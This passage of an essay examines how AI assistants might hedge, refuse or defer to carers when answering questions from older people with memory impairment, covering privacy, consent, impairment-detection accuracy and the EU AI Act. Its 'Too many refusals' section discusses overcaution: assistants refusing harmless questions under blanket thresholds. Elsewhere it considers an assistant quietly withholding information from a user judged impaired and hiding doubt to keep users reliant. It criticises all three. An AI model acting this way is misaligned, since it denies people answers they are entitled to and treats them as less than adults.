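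A relative can also check answers before the user hears them. In an earlier example, an assistant flagged 20 answers in 100, including eight of its ten wrong ones. If a daughter caught every error in those 20, two wrong answers would be left. But she was not at the appointment either. If she confirms the dose by reading the assistant's own note, her confirmation adds confidence but no new information, so she needs the clinic's letter or the label. If she is at work when the tablet is due, the assistant has to say that the answer is still waiting to be checked.

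### Matching the signal to the person

No experiment has compared these signals in people with memory impairment, so every match below is partly a guess.

| User | Signal to try first | Evidence from this group | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adult | A short hedge on doubtful answers only, with the recording or source beside it | Corrections lower false beliefs, but part of the effect fades within a week. A warning note raised intentions to check. | That a selective hedge would lead older people to catch more wrong answers |
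| Person with MCI | The label or pill box, then a named person whom the assistant offers to ring | Errorless learning helped in some small studies and not in others | That people would go to the box when told to, and that a hedge would fade sooner than in healthy people |
| Person with dementia | No doubtful answer on anything risky. The assistant gives one instruction and sends the question to a carer or the clinic. | Most people with mild to moderate dementia could relearn everyday tasks with a therapist's help | That withholding a doubtful answer is safer than hedging it, and that someone will respond in time |

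The match for MCI is the most useful and probably the least risky to try, because a person who does not need the label loses only a few seconds by reading it. It also doesn't require deciding whether the person will remember a warning. When the woman with the tablets asks her question, the assistant could say, "The dose is on the label of the box. Shall I wait while you read it?" Waiting matters because she may accept the suggestion and then forget it on the way to the kitchen.

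For dementia, the case rests on the reasoning about claims and warnings. Someone who has forgotten the warning by evening may still find the dose familiar. But many people in the early stages would understand a hedge at the time, so an assistant could still hedge when they will act at once or when a mistake would do little harm. The German trial suggests that people with dementia can learn a routine such as reading the label, though a therapist taught its participants in person over several weeks.

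Diagnosis is a crude guide to how well someone can check an answer. A person with MCI who has kept her own accounts for 50 years may check a bill better than a healthy neighbour. The kind of question matters as well. An assistant might give the same woman a plain answer about the garden centre's opening hours, hedge about a television programme, and direct her to the box when she asks about her tablets.

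### Too many refusals

A cautious designer could set one high confidence threshold for all questions, but the assistant would then refuse harmless ones along with dangerous ones. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, an uncaught mistake −1, and a caught mistake or a refusal 0. An assistant that is right nine times in ten should then answer even a user who catches only 6% of its errors, because its answers are worth about 0.81 to her on average. Yona and colleagues' simulation showed that such caution can withhold many right answers.

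Someone who hears "Please ask your doctor" whenever she asks about her health may also come to expect refusals, stop asking, and go back to guessing or ringing her daughter six times a day. Many participants in the SMART4MD trial abandoned an app that was much less annoying than this. A company worried about lawsuits still has an incentive to refuse, since it is less likely to be sued for withholding an answer than for giving a wrong one.

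Setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be partly answers this objection. But someone then has to judge the harm, and an assistant may not recognise which questions are dangerous. "Can I have grapefruit for breakfast?" sounds harmless unless the assistant knows that the person asking takes a medicine that grapefruit affects.

### Who decides, and who watches

The benefit and harm in the formula are value judgements, and it is not obvious that a designer should make them. One woman may prefer a doubtful answer now to a certain one tomorrow, and another may accept more risk to avoid troubling the clinic. Memory loss alone does not take away the right to make such choices. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can decide for herself unless someone establishes that she cannot, and it does not treat an unwise decision as proof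 of incapacity.

An assistant that quietly withholds a note from her because software or a relative has classed her as impaired treats her as less than an adult. It can decline honestly by saying, "I have a note about this, but I don't trust it. The answer is on the label." If she insists on hearing the note, the case for reading it to her is strong when she understands the risk, and weaker when she has forgotten the warning by the time she asks again. Sending her to the label mostly avoids this conflict, because she can still read the answer for herself.

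She could also choose the settings while her memory is still good enough, deciding which questions go to her daughter and when. Her wishes may change, and she may later object to an arrangement she does not remember making. Regular reminders of the arrangement and an easy way to stop it would help.

Using carers as checkers reduces the privacy of the person being helped. Each time a daughter is asked to check something, she learns about her mother's health, money or worries. Some relatives are controlling, and a few are stealing. Even a kind daughter who receives a daily list of her mother's mistakes may start to take over decisions that her mother can still make. The assistant can limit these risks by sending only the question that needs checking, telling the mother that it is doing so, and letting her choose different people for different subjects. Her sister could confirm appointments,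 for example, without seeing anything about medicines.

### Guessing who is impaired

To signal doubt differently to different people, an assistant needs information about each user's memory. The user or her clinic can provide this, but many people with memory problems have no diagnosis or would rather not disclose one. Software could try to infer impairment from the way the user talks.

*MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a robot dog with a tablet on its head that gives reminders, games and memory cues to people with Alzheimer's disease. The system estimates the severity of a user's impairment from transcripts of their speech and adapts to it. The researchers tested this on recordings of people describing a picture of children stealing biscuits. The classifier identified about 74% of the descriptions by people with Alzheimer's disease and correctly classified about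 86% of those by healthy people. It scored 100% on three other language tasks, but a language model wrote the "healthy" answers for those tasks, and the researchers attribute the perfect scores to this.

Those rates would cause trouble in a product for the general public. Suppose 100 of 1,000 older users have Alzheimer's disease. The software would flag 74 of them and miss 26. It would also flag about 130 of the 900 healthy users, so nearly two-thirds of the people it flagged would be healthy. MCI is milder and probably harder to detect, and talking to a smart speaker is a different task from describing a picture. Smaili and colleagues present their summaries as support for carers, not as a diagnosis.

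An assistant may not often need to guess whether a user's memory is impaired. The threshold for answering hardly differs between a healthy user who catches 28% of errors and an impaired one who catches 6%, and both benefit from reading the label. They differ more in whether they will follow a suggestion through, which the assistant can find out by asking whether they have read the label yet. Having everyone wait a few seconds would be fairer than secretly judging each person's mind, and less likely to go wrong.

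### The legal limits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

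The ban would clearly cover a company that used signs of memory loss to sell someone the same supplement every week. It might also cover hiding doubt from such users to keep them relying on a product, if people came to serious harm, because the effect counts as well as the aim. It probably would not cover an honest mistake about a dose, because a wrong answer is not in itself exploitation. The ban therefore sets an outer limit but gives designers no guidance on when an assistant should hedge, decline to answer or ring the clinic.

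This provision appears to allow an assistant to adapt to a user's impairment to protect her, but doing so relies on health data, which EU data protection law specially protects. A software estimate that someone has dementia is hard to classify as anything else. A company would generally need her explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use it. Asking for consent raises the original problem again, because she has to understand the request when she agrees and may later forget that she agreed.
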